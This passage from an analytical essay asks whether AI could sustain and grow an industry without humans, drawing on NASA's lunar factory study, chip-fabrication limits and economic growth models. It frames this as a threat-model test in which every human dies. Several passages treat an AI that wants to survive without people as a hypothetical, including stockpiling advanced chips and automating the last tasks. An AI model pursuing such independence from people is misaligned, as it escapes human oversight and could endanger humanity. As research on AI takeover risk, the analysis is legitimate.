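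Redesigning workplaces could also make up for robots' poor dexterity. Lee suggested that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy fingers could do most tasks if machines had bigger knobs. A new chip factory could include such changes from the start, but altering every old power station and mine would cost far more.

Lee nevertheless expects specialised machines with a human helper to remain cheaper for many tasks. A simple robot bolted to the floor might do 90% of a job, and it doesn't need legs if someone brings it parts. Kulkarni (2026) similarly argues in *The Three Bottlenecks Preventing C-3PO's Arrival* that the robots already paying off for manufacturers are specialised ones.

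Suppose 20 such machines share one helper who earns $30 an hour. The helper adds only $1.50 an hour to the cost of running each machine, so a company would gain little by replacing all 20 with more versatile robots. It could save more by replacing just the helper, but the replacement robot would have to carry parts, clear jams and fix whatever breaks well enough to avoid stopping 20 machines. Lee's argument explains why a company might stop after automating 95 or 99% of the work, even if it could automate the rest at some expense. An AI that wanted to survive without people would have a reason to pay that expense.

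Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments are now rising quickly, but Lee was thinking of robots that take over jobs, and most of these entertain people or collect data. Cotra would also count specialised machines as progress if they reduced the number of people AI needs.

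## How small could a self-reproducing industry be?

A factory whose robots did every job would still need to buy steel, bearings, solvents and chips from other factories, which have suppliers of their own. Von Neumann's constructor avoided this problem because he gave it a store of finished parts. A self-sufficient AI would need a set of machines that could make one another from raw materials. The smaller that set could be, the easier it would be to do without the human economy.

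### Closure

A productive system's closure is the share of its own needs that it can meet. NASA's *Replicating Systems Concepts* (1982), based on a ten-week study in 1980, explains what full closure would take. The system must extract every material it is made of and generate the energy to process it (closure of materials and energy). It must turn those materials into every component, down to the screws (closure of parts). It must also direct all this work itself (closure of information). In each case, it must produce enough, quickly enough, to meet its needs.

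Robots that build robots may have very little closure, meaning that they make little of what they need to reproduce themselves. Freitas and Zachary (1981) described a plant that the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc was about to open, where robots would make other robots with only 100 people supervising them. But Fanuc relied on other companies for metal and chips.

Closure of parts is hard to plan because a machine added to fill one gap has parts of its own, which may create new gaps. Suppose a design starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires q new kinds on average. The total is then

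1,000 × (1 + q + q² + …) = 1,000 / (1 − q).

The system needs 2,000 kinds of part if q is 0.5 and 10,000 if q is 0.9. If q is 1 or more, the list of parts never ends. We know the list does end, because the world economy makes all its own machines, but it uses human labour to do so. NASA concluded that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown.

### The last five per cent

A system of mass M and closure c must import (1 − c)M to double, so its imports grow as it does. A 100-ton factory with 95% closure imports 5 tons for its first doubling and 2,560 tons for its tenth. Raising closure to 99% would cut imports to a fifth, but after another two or three doublings they would return to their earlier level.

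If the outside world can send only 5 tons a year, the factory can add only 100 tons a year, however fast its own machines work. If the imported parts also wear out after ten years, growth stops at 1,000 tons, because replacements then use up the whole supply. In Cotra's test, where everyone dies, the supply is zero, so the factory could grow only until its stock of imported parts ran out, and would then shrink as the installed ones failed.

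### NASA's lunar factory

The 1980 team designed a 100-ton "seed" factory that would land on the Moon, spend a year unpacking itself and then make 100 tons of its own components every year. The team chose the seed's mass partly because four Apollo missions could have carried about that much, and picked the one-year replication time as a trial value. It then estimated the mass of each component.

| Component | Mass (tons) |
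|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15.3 to 76.4 |
| Solar panels | 22 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Assembly, storage, transport and repair | 6.1 to 7.2 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1 to 20.4 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Navigation beacons | 1 |
| Total | 63 to 146 |

The total is consistent with a 100-ton seed, but NASA called the figures crude and the design a proof of principle. The factory would need about 1.7 megawatts of power.

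The team examined materials most closely. For each element, it calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of machinery:

R = O / (E × I),

where O is the element's share of the machinery, I is its share of the soil and E is the fraction that the factory manages to extract, which the team took to be 93%. Lunar soil contains only 14.4 parts per million of copper. If copper made up 1% of the machinery, the factory would have to process about 750 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. Aluminium makes up 6.8% of the soil, so the same amount of aluminium would need only 0.16 kilograms. The design therefore uses aluminium for its wires.

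A factory that used all 84 elements common in American industry would have to process 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, an appendix to the study, says such a factory would take 100 to 1,000 years to replicate itself. The team reduced the soil to 45 kilograms by cutting the list to 18 elements, including those needed for chips.

The case that the seed could make all its own parts is weaker. Another appendix, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, offers only a plausibility argument, because the team estimated that a rigorous demonstration would take tens of thousands of hours. The team guessed that the seed would have about a million parts of a thousand kinds. Industry uses perhaps 300 fabrication methods, but the team thought four would be enough: casting in plaster moulds, depositing metal vapour, drawing fibres from molten rock, and cutting with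 lasers.

The design is meant to reach full closure, chips included. But NASA suggested that it might be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95% and import the rest from Earth. It called these imports "vitamins" and gave microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as examples.

Closure of information looked difficult in 1980, and the team left open the possibility that people on Earth would run the factory by remote control. Storage is no longer a problem, since the 272 billion bits the team set aside for describing the factory come to 34 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. AGI could supply the judgement that remote operators would have provided. But AGI needs far more computing than a factory controller does, so using it would make it harder for the factory to produce all its own parts.

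### Later designs still import their chips

Later designers have mostly started with partial closure. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016), Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues calculated that landing as little as 12 tons of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years could start an industry that would eventually sustain itself. By the end of those 20 years, the industry would have 156 tons of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. People would operate the machines remotely at first. The industry would import electronics in the early stages and make chips on the Moon only in the later ones. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) estimates that each ton landed near the Moon's poles requires about four tons in low Earth orbit, so starting small saves a great deal of launching.

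Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, designed a spacecraft that would mine asteroids and print copies of itself. The probe could reproduce 47 of its 70 kilograms. The other 23 include the computers, sensors, radios, solar cells and wiring. Printers that can make electronics or solar cells weigh over 100 kilograms, more than the probe itself, and are hard to copy, so the first probe would carry a set of these parts from Earth for each descendant. Ten descendants would need 230 kilograms of parts, and replication would end when these ran out.

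Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, proposed a factory that would make simple parts from local materials and get its computers and most complicated machinery from Earth. Shubov thought that even solar cells, with semiconductor layers less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick, might be too difficult for a lunar base to make. Almost all the machinery would be local after 10 to 12 doublings, but the factory would still need a crew, which would grow by a factor of "a little less than 2" with each doubling. At a factor of 1.9, the crew would be 613 times as large after ten doublings. Shubov suspected that a fully independent factory might have to wait until people had colonised the solar system, but he was not considering AI that could replace the crew.

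### Would cruder chips do?

Chips are the hardest part for a self-reproducing factory to make because they need purer materials and finer work than anything else in the factory. NASA's plaster moulds would be accurate to about a tenth of a millimetre, while the transistors on an H100 are about 50 millionths of a millimetre apart, which is 2,000 times finer. The machines that make such chips have very long parts lists themselves. Designers have had little reason to work out how the factory could make chips, because they are light enough for a space mission to bring along easily.

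The 1980 study included a chip plant, but its estimates of the plant's mass disagree. The main table lists 3 tons of electronics equipment, while *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* gives 7 tons and a power demand of about 20 kilowatts, citing a personal communication. Neither estimate comes with a parts list. A plant for very crude chips can be small. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, then a student, made working chips in his parents' garage with features a hundredth of a millimetre wide. But he used second-hand equipment and bought his silicon wafers, so his garage had almost no closure.

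Crude chips would be good enough for controlling pumps, furnaces and simple robots, as they were in factories in 1980. Running AI on them would take much more energy than running it on modern chips. The energy a transistor uses each time it switches is roughly proportional to its size and to the square of its voltage. A transistor with dimensions 100 times as large, running at 5 volts instead of 0.8, uses about 3,900 times as much energy per switch.

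The table applies this rule to the work of one H100, which draws 0.7 kilowatts. The last two columns show how many AI workers the lunar factory's 1.7 megawatts could run if they used all of it, based on the earlier estimates of either one chip per worker or 150 workers per chip.

| Chips | Relative dimensions | Voltage | Power for one H100's work | Workers at one per chip | Workers at 150 per chip |
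|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 kW | 2,400 | 360,000 |
| Late 1990s | 10 | 1.6 | 28 kW | 61 | 9,100 |
| About 1980 | 100 | 5 | 2,700 kW | 0.6 | 93 |

The larger circuits also need far more silicon. Compared with a transistor in an H100, one from about 1980 covers 10,000 times the area and switches at about a hundredth of the speed, so matching an H100 would take roughly a million times as much silicon. The H100's processor weighs about 1.5 grams without its packaging, and the equivalent in 1980 chips would weigh about 1.5 tons. These figures are rough, but an AI population that had to fall back on such chips would clearly shrink or think much more slowly.

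As a compromise, the AI could use crude chips to run the machinery and keep the advanced ones for its own computation. About 680,000 bare H100 processors weigh one ton, so a large stockpile would take up very little room. The stockpile would give the AI time to build better chip plants in stages, if enough of the advanced chips lasted until the new plants could replace them. Chips from the late 1990s would be a much more useful intermediate goal than those from 1980, though chip factories were already large and complicated by the late 1990s.

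### How much could a machine economy leave out?

Machines don't need food, clothing or homes, so an economy without people could stop making most of today's goods. If households and governments consume about three-quarters of world output, as in the earlier headcount, the remaining quarter is a first guess at how much of today's output such an economy would keep producing.

But most of the goods such an economy could drop are easy to make. Closing every bakery and shirt factory would shrink the economy, but lithography machines would be as complicated as before. The economy could simplify its most difficult manufacturing only by accepting worse products, such as slower chips or heavier motors, which would take more energy and material to do the same work.

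NASA's reduction from 84 elements to 18 shows how much such sacrifices can save when the raw material is lunar soil. They would save less on Earth, where ores are richer. Copper ore is typically about 0.6% copper, over 400 times the concentration in lunar soil. An AI on Earth would also have plenty of air, water and scrap metal.

An AI on Earth would not have to fit its industry into 100 tons either. If it could run the factories that people left behind, it would start with an economy that already makes all its own parts, and could gradually simplify that economy. The minimum size of a seed industry matters a great deal for a mission to the Moon, but on Earth it matters mainly to an AI that wants to build a separate industry, or one that inherits more factories than it has robots to run.

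### Machines that grow

AI might also replace today's industry with something much smaller. Cotra suggests that AI systems might eventually run on microscopic machines, similar to bacteria, that copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. In her debate with Lee, she described a possible start in which very capable AI in a data centre would direct people and robots in laboratory research until they produced small, partly biological machines that could reproduce. AI might then become self-sufficient without automating the mines and chip factories.

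Bacteria show that tiny replicators are possible. *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, weighs about a trillionth of a gram and can double in 20 minutes in a rich broth. At that rate, one cell's descendants would weigh as much as NASA's seed factory after 22 hours, though they would run out of food long before then. *E. coli* can grow on little more than sugar and mineral salts, and some other bacteria need only light, air, water and minerals. These bacteria achieve complete closure in every sense that NASA listed.

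A simplified cell, like a simplified factory, needs more supplies from outside. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute cut a bacterium down to 473 genes, about a ninth as many as *E. coli* has. It could still reproduce, but only in a broth that supplied many of the molecules it could not make, including vitamins. The researchers did not know what 149 of its genes did.

Bacteria reproduce themselves, but they do not show that a self-reproducing machine could run an AI. The human brain is better evidence, because it grows from food and runs on about 20 watts. However, it takes years to mature, and nobody knows how to load a program into a brain. Until somebody invents a biological or microscopic replacement for the chip, the AI doing that research would still depend on ordinary chips and the industry that makes them.

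Lee did not rule this route out, and thought enough capable AI would probably "figure something out". But he suspected it would require a different kind of technology that could take decades to develop. He compared the problem to building a mechanical bird. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but engineers are nowhere near making one that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. Cotra found it hard to give a faster breakthrough a very low probability, because she expects systems far more intelligent than people to discover new technology much sooner than Lee predicts. The unexplained genes support Lee's caution, because people had studied bacteria for over a century and still did not know what those genes did. They are weaker evidence about how long the work would take an AI that could run thousands of experiments at once, especially as bacteria grow fast enough to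 give results within a day.

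## How fast could an economy without workers grow?

A self-reproducing industry can grow quickly even if it is large. The world economy already makes all its own machines, but at 3% growth a year it takes 23 years to double. One reason it doesn't grow much faster is that nobody can manufacture workers.

### Factories can multiply and workers cannot

If a country built a second copy of every factory it has, output would not double, because nobody would be free to staff the copies. Each extra machine is worth less than the last when the number of workers stays the same, so companies have little reason to build more. Binder points out that people consume about four-fifths of what the American economy produces, and most of the rest replaces equipment that has worn out.

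For most of history, the number of workers did rise with output. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grant-making organisation where Binder works, uses this to explain why growth sped up over the last 10,000 years. More output supported more people, who then produced still more. This link broke in the late nineteenth century with the demographic transition, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. Capable robots would restore the link, because an economy could again turn its output into workers.

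Robots could also be very profitable. A robot that does $30-an-hour work around the clock produces $262,800 of value a year, so if it costs $30,000 it pays for itself in about six weeks. This assumes that the robot is as fast as a person, never stops for repairs and costs nothing to run. It also assumes that mass production brings the price down to $30,000, and that the work is still worth $30 an hour once millions of robots compete to do it. A $100,000 robot that worked at half a person's speed and spent half its time out of service would take about 18 months to pay for itself.

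The computing needed to control the robots might be cheaper still. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the longer 2026 calculation behind his article, Binder estimates that an eight-chip server and its share of a data centre cost $425,000, and assumes that the server can do the thinking of about 130 full-time workers. If each worker's time is worth $30 an hour, the server would pay for itself in three weeks. The 130-worker figure depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power, and the plausible range for that estimate spans a factor of 10,000.

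Even with a six-week payback, the number of robots might take longer than six weeks to double. Robots come from factories, which need steel, machine tools and electricity. To double its robots every year, an economy would eventually have to double its supply of all of these every year too.

### What each industry needs from the others

To find out how fast everything could grow together, Binder used input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. They record what each industry buys from the others, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into aluminium. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. Binder took the 2017 American tables and added government data on how much equipment each industry has and how fast it wears out.

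In an economy that does not trade, everything produced in a year has one of four uses:

x = Ax + gBx + Dx + c.

Here x is output, and Ax is the part of it that producers use up in making other things, such as the electricity used in a smelter. B is the capital (buildings and equipment) needed for each unit of yearly output, so an economy growing at rate g has to add gBx of new capital a year. Dx is the output that replaces worn-out capital, and c is what people consume. When c is zero, the highest g that satisfies the equation is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

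With a single industry, A, B and D are ordinary numbers, and the equation becomes

g = (1 − A − D) / B.

A simple hypothetical case is an economy that makes only machines. It has $150 million worth of them, which produce another $100 million worth a year. Production uses up $40 million of this output, and $15 million replaces worn-out machines. The remaining $45 million increases the stock by 30% a year. With continuous compounding, a stock growing at rate g doubles in 0.69/g years, which is 2.3 years in this case.

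Now suppose robots run the same machines for twice as many hours. Output rises to $200 million and the amount used up rises to $80 million. If machines wear out with age rather than use, replacements still cost $15 million, which leaves $105 million. Growth rises to 70% a year and the doubling time falls to one year. If wear doubled too, the doubling time would be 1.2 years.

With many industries, x becomes a list of outputs, and A, B and D become tables with an entry for each pair of industries. Growth is fastest when every industry expands at the same rate, because a slower industry would leave the others short of its output. 1/g is then the largest eigenvalue of (I − A − D)⁻¹B, where I is the identity matrix.

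### From ten months to two years

Binder's full calculation covers 398 industries, plus one that makes robots and one that runs data centres. He started with free labour and then added more realistic assumptions one at a time. The growth rates in the table are for factories that operate around the clock, as in a wartime emergency, but still stop for maintenance. The last column gives the doubling time if factories keep today's hours.

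| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (years) | Doubling time at today's hours (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.79 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Mining and energy become dearer | 0.70 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Construction takes time | 0.59 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

Robots and computing make little difference to growth at Binder's central prices, because together they are only about 2% of this economy's output. If they cost ten times as much, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46 and the doubling time rises to 1.5 years. Binder's claim that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly seems too strong.

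The energy step is probably too optimistic. Binder estimates that building a second copy of the world's capital would take 700 billion to one trillion barrels of oil, out of about 1.5 trillion that remain. Coal and gas would last longer, but burning so much of them would badly damage the climate. For an economy that runs entirely on solar power with four hours of battery storage, his growth rate is 0.45, even at the prices projected for 2030, compared with 0.70 at the same stage in the table. With the same delays and consumption, the solar economy would double in about 3.5 years instead of 2.2. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of storage is not nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

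Construction time slows growth because a half-built factory ties up capital without producing anything. The figures in the table use an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Binder also tried average delays of six months for equipment and two years for buildings. With no other allowance for consumption or more expensive energy, these longer delays reduced the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46.

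Consumption makes the largest difference. Economists often model the choice between consuming now and investing for later with the formula

growth rate = (g − ρ) / η,

where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. Binder's last row fits a ρ of 0.1 and an η of 1.5, which means reinvesting a little over half of what could be reinvested. People choose how much to save, so this is the least certain of the five steps.

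Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser data and today's operating hours. The doubling times ranged from about one year in France to 1.8 years in Germany, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, where the data looked distorted. So the result does not depend on something peculiar to American industry.

### Getting there from today's economy

These rates apply to an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth, and no country has that mix. Machinery would have to rise from about 1% of American output to 17%, and construction from 5% to almost 20%. Binder modelled the change with a simplified table of 71 industries and found that total output would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. The number of robots would go from almost none to tens of millions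 within a few years.

Prices of physical goods would rise at first as investors outbid one another for machine tools and builders. Binder thinks factories might even hire more people during the boom.

A simple formula gives a similar delay. Suppose investors put a share s of today's output into a fully automated sector every year, and the sector also reinvests everything it makes. If it needs k units of capital for each unit of yearly output, the time it takes to produce as much as today's whole economy is

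t = ln(1 + kg/s) / g.

With g at 0.59 and k at 1.5, investing 10% of today's output gives a wait of 3.9 years, and investing 1% gives 7.6 years. Cutting the investment by nine-tenths therefore less than doubles the wait, because most of the sector's growth comes from its own output. Both waits are counted from the point when machines can do every job in the sector.

### Other estimates of the doubling time

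Davidson and Hadshar used two simpler methods in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. They first compared the value factories add each year with the value of their physical capital. In 2022 American manufacturing added about 48 cents for each dollar of its capital, so it would take about two years to add as much value as its capital was worth. They expected round-the-clock operation to outweigh the cost of replacing human labour, and better management by AI to speed up production further. With these changes, they estimated it would take a year or less.

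The other method starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. The robot works three times as many hours and is assumed to be twice as productive per hour, so it does $240,000 of work a year and pays for itself in five months.

But the price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the factory's owner can spread that cost over perhaps ten years. For the number of robots to double in one year, the new factories have to earn back their cost in that year, which makes this part of the price ten times as high. Building the factories in weeks would also be very expensive. Davidson and Hadshar raised the estimate to one or two years, then lowered it to about a year because AI would also replace the office workers and engineers whose pay is part of a robot's cost.

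They concluded that, in the real world, the first doublings would probably take a few years each. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years at times of high demand. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as manufacturers gain experience. Judging from other industries, they think the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If the first doublings took two years each and the growth rate doubled after every three, the first three doublings would take six years, the next three would take three years, and the next three would take 18 months. At that pace, an unlimited number of doublings would fit within 12 years, so some physical limit would have to stop the process before then. Forethought suggests that doubling times might eventually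 fall to days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Those animals show that complex things can reproduce quickly, but they don't show that industrial plants such as steelworks could do the same.

The agreement between these estimates and Binder's is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method, and they put less weight on the second.

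Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, reached a similar figure in 2001 by a different route. His model gives a growth rate of

(a + hn + mp) / (1 − k − m),

where a is the growth of general technology, n is the growth of the human population and p is the rate at which computers get cheaper. The weights h, k and m measure how much output depends on human labour, ordinary capital and computers. Hanson assumed that technology improves by 1% a year, that population grows by 1.5% and that the price of computers halves every two years, which makes p about 35%.

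Before machines can do human jobs, h is 0.25, k is 0.5 and m is 0.02, and the economy grows by 4.3% a year. Once computers can do all the work, the weight on human labour moves to computers, so h falls to zero and m rises to 0.27. Growth rises to 45% a year, and the doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. If a fifth of the weight on labour stays with people, because customers want people to provide some services, the doubling time is 27 months.

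Hanson's result depends on computers continuing to get cheaper. If their price stopped falling, p would be zero and growth would return to 4.3%, even with every job automated. In Binder's model, the economy doubles in about a year without any progress in technology. The difference comes from their assumptions about scale. In Hanson's model, doubling every input produces only 1.7 times as much output, while in Binder's it produces twice as much. Binder's assumption is reasonable for factories, since a second identical factory should produce as much as the first. Hanson's is closer to the truth for anything that depends on land or ore, which nobody can duplicate.

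### Old methods, hidden chips and scarce metals

Binder's calculation assumes that every industry keeps its 2017 methods, which probably biases his growth estimate downward. Those methods rely on long-lasting machines and few people because companies chose them when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap. With abundant robot labour, it might be better to use cheaper equipment and more labour. Binder told a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that he had found faster growth rates with older American tables, from times when industry used more labour.

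The tables also lump different goods together. The government's main data on capital cover only about 70 groups of industries, so each of the 398 industries is assigned the average for its group. The most advanced chips are counted within a much larger electronics sector, and a reader argued that the difficulty of doubling their production every year might be the main limit on growth. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital needed, and that the economy could make up for slow deliveries by expanding chip production more. He admitted he had not studied the problem in detail.

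Even a part that accounts for a small share of spending can stop a production line if it is missing, and all the most advanced chips depend on ASML's lithography machines. Another reader suggested that cruder chips would be much easier to produce in large numbers, but running AI on them would take far more energy.

Metals limit how large the economy can get more than how fast it can start growing. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital would take about as much copper as people have mined so far. Growing tenfold takes 3.3 doublings, or four to seven years at the last two rates in the main table. Binder estimates that an economy that size would be mining ore with about 0.15% copper. Below about 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains, and the energy needed to extract it may be 100 to 1,000 times higher. Aluminium can replace copper in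 most wiring, since an aluminium wire with 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one carries the same current at half the weight.

Some rarer metals are harder to replace. A reader calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the economy produces. This wouldn't be necessary during the first few doublings, and the reader granted that people would use less gold as its price rose. But gold is important in electronics, and Binder's table of metals does not include it.

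The biggest assumption is that machines can do all the work. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about these results in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*. A person who reposted the interview on another forum commented that the results make an industrial explosion look possible but are very little help in judging how likely it is, which seems right. Binder writes in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen, and that they may be right. The calculation cannot show whether robots will become good enough, or what happens if a few tasks still need people.

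### Who would buy the output?

In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader accepted that the growth was physically possible but asked, "who is buying a car every other day?" Companies build factories because they expect to sell something, and the chain of sales usually ends with a person who wants the product.

The fastest-growing economy would make few cars for people. Construction and machinery would be more than a third of its output, and other factories would buy them. Another reader compared this economy to a video game in which a player lands on an alien planet and builds ever larger automated factories, which can keep doubling whether or not the local animals want the products.

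That answers the question of physical possibility, but the game has a player who wants bigger factories. In a real economy, someone has to own the machines and choose to reinvest their output. The first reader pointed this out and asked whether the owners would keep building for its own sake. Suggested motives included arms races and attempts to remake the world to fit an ideology. The reader thought these were special cases rather than a normal continuation of today's economy.

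Ordinary human wants could absorb a lot of growth before such motives were needed. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or at least three doublings. People could also consume more while the economy expanded. He calculates that if the economy reinvested half its output, its size and the supply of goods to people would both double every 20 months.

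People would still need money to buy those goods. In Hanson's model, wages eventually fall as fast as the price of computers, so anyone who lived only on wages would become very poor. Total human income could still rise quickly if people kept a fixed share of the capital. Demand would then depend on who owned the machines. A few very rich owners might stop wanting more goods much sooner than eight billion people with equal shares would.

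Competition could push owners to reinvest even if they did not want more goods. Binder imagines two countries of equal size that could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first will have about twice the other's production after two years. A government that feared its neighbour might find it hard to reinvest less. But governments have sometimes agreed to limit weapons, and voters might prefer higher consumption to a larger stock of machines. The von Neumann rate is therefore the maximum growth rate for a given set of methods, and the actual rate depends on the owners' choices.

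If AI controlled the factories itself, as in Cotra's test where every human dies, it would not need customers. It would only need a goal that more machines would help it reach.

### When automation can pay for itself

Before that, automation has to be paid for out of people's savings, much of which comes from wages. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) studies when this dependence would end. Its model has three sources of income: human labour, ordinary capital such as buildings, and "artificial labour", meaning AI and robots that do human work but that people can own and multiply like machines. Owners and workers each save a fixed fraction of their income.

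Breakaway occurs when

saving from capital and artificial labour ≥ the investment needed to continue automating.

That investment includes maintaining the machines and AI systems as well as automating more tasks. The table gives a made-up example in which the investment costs 23 units a year, owners save 40% of their income, and workers save 10%.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 97 |
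| Income from ordinary capital | 35 | 34 |
| Income from artificial labour | 15 | 25 |
| Income from human labour | 50 | 38 |
| Owners' saving | 20 | 23.6 |
| Workers' saving | 5 | 3.8 |

In the earlier year, the owners' 20 units are not enough to continue automation without some of the workers' savings. In the later year, the owners can pay for all of it because they receive more of the output, even though output has fallen slightly. Edhan and Hellman prove that further automation can strengthen breakaway even while it reduces output, as long as the shift in income is large enough to cover both the lost output and the extra cost of automating.

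Automation can stall if it reduces wages before the owners' savings have grown enough, because wages provide part of its funding. But in this model, more artificial labour lowers workers' total income only if the elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labour is above 1/α, where α is ordinary capital's share of income. With a share of 35%, the threshold is about 2.9.

Edhan and Hellman did not fit their model to data, so it gives no date for breakaway. The model also simplifies by fixing saving rates. Owners who expected Binder's growth rates might save far more than they do now, and governments could pay for automation through taxes or borrowing.

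Breakaway also concerns whose savings pay for automation rather than who does the work. An economy could pass it while people still did essential jobs in its factories, and the owners whose savings replaced workers' savings would still be people. Machines can also do nearly all the work while further automation still depends on the remaining workers' savings.

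## What happens while some tasks still need people?

An economy can double every year or two without workers only if machines can do every job in it. For some time machines may be able to do nearly all of those jobs, and the few tasks left to people could limit how fast the rest of the economy grows.

### One task in twenty

Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks and 100 workers, one on each task. Machines then learn to do 95 of the tasks in unlimited amounts, but people still have to do the other five.

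If no task can replace another, the scarcest task limits output. Each of the five human tasks still has one worker, so output stays the same. If the 95 displaced workers all move to those five tasks, each task will have 20 workers and output can rise 20-fold.

With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the economy can partly make up for a scarce task by using more of the others. For 100 equal tasks, the substitution formula becomes

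1/Y = the average of 1/y over all the tasks,

where Y is output and y is the amount of each task. At the start, every y is 1 and so is Y. When machines do 95 tasks without limit, 1/y falls to zero for those tasks. The average falls to 5/100, or 0.05, and output rises to 20. If the freed workers then move, 1/y falls to 1/20 for the five human tasks. The average is then 0.0025, and output rises to 400.

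For any elasticity σ below 1, output can rise at most 20^(σ/(1−σ))-fold if nobody moves and 20^(1/(1−σ))-fold if everybody does. Both formulas follow from the automation model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), which sets σ at 0.3.

| Elasticity | Nobody moves | Half the freed workers move | All of them move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10.5 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 38 | 72 |
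| 0.5 | 20 | 210 | 400 |

The example starts with people doing every task, which has not been true for centuries. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines were already doing 81% of the tasks in American business by 2023. If people went from doing 19 of every 100 tasks to doing five, and no task could replace another, moving the freed workers to the remaining five would raise output only 3.8-fold. The factor of 20 is right only if the remaining 5% is 5% of the work people do today.

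### People in the right places

Binder uses the simplest version of this arithmetic to argue that a few tasks that still need people would not prevent very fast growth. If people still have to handle one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, and he thinks somebody will probably have automated the rest by then. Twenty-fold growth takes 4.3 doublings. His main estimates for factories that run around the clock range from one to 2.2 years per doubling, so engineers would have roughly four to ten years to automate the remaining tasks.

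The calculation treats the leftover work as if it were all in one place, but Lee expects it to be scattered. Besides mining, he mentioned logging, replacing fibre-optic cables on telephone poles and connecting them in crawl spaces.

Suppose a mine employs 100 people and robots take over 99% of their work. The remaining work amounts to one full-time job, so the same 100 people could in principle staff 100 mines. But if someone has to be on site day and night in case a robot gets stuck, each mine needs 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, and the 100 people can staff only about 24 mines. With the same requirement, robots would free nobody at a pumping station that already has just one person on duty at a time.

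Lee's objection therefore lowers Binder's factor of 20, and by a lot if most sites are small. Travelling crews could cover several sites if repairs can wait a few hours. A growing machine economy could also build larger mines and design new buildings without crawl spaces.

The freed workers also have to be able to do the jobs that are left. An accountant who loses her job to software may never be much good at repairing telephone lines. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) allows for this by giving each skill its own set of tasks, so that workers can move only within that set. If only half the freed workers in the 95/5 example could do the remaining tasks, the limits would be about half as high, as the table shows. The limits would also be about half as high if all the freed workers moved but were half as good as the people already there.

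The last tasks may also be the hardest to automate, because companies tend to start with the easy ones. Jones and Tonetti build this into their model by fitting a curve to American data since 1950. Near the end of the curve, halving the share of tasks left to people requires machines about 11 times as productive, if wages and the cost of machines stay the same. But if a handful of tasks held up the whole economy, wages for the people who could do them would rise sharply, and even a clumsy machine might then be worth using.

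Companies would also have a strong reason to work on those tasks first. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines at every task by the same proportion. Coey (2026) objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that inventors would focus on whatever was holding up production.

### Why some economists expect decades of modest growth

Computing is the usual example of a huge improvement that did not transform growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones, who points out that a desktop computer is now about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s. Its user is not 100 million times as productive, and the American economy went on growing at about 2% a year. Jones calls the tasks that hold output back "weak links". *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026)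 gives the example of a computer that inverts a matrix almost instantly, although a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones concludes that growth will not speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of such tasks.

Jones and Tonetti put numbers on this. If machines could do a group of tasks in unlimited amounts, and those tasks now account for a share s of the economy, output would rise by a factor of

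(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

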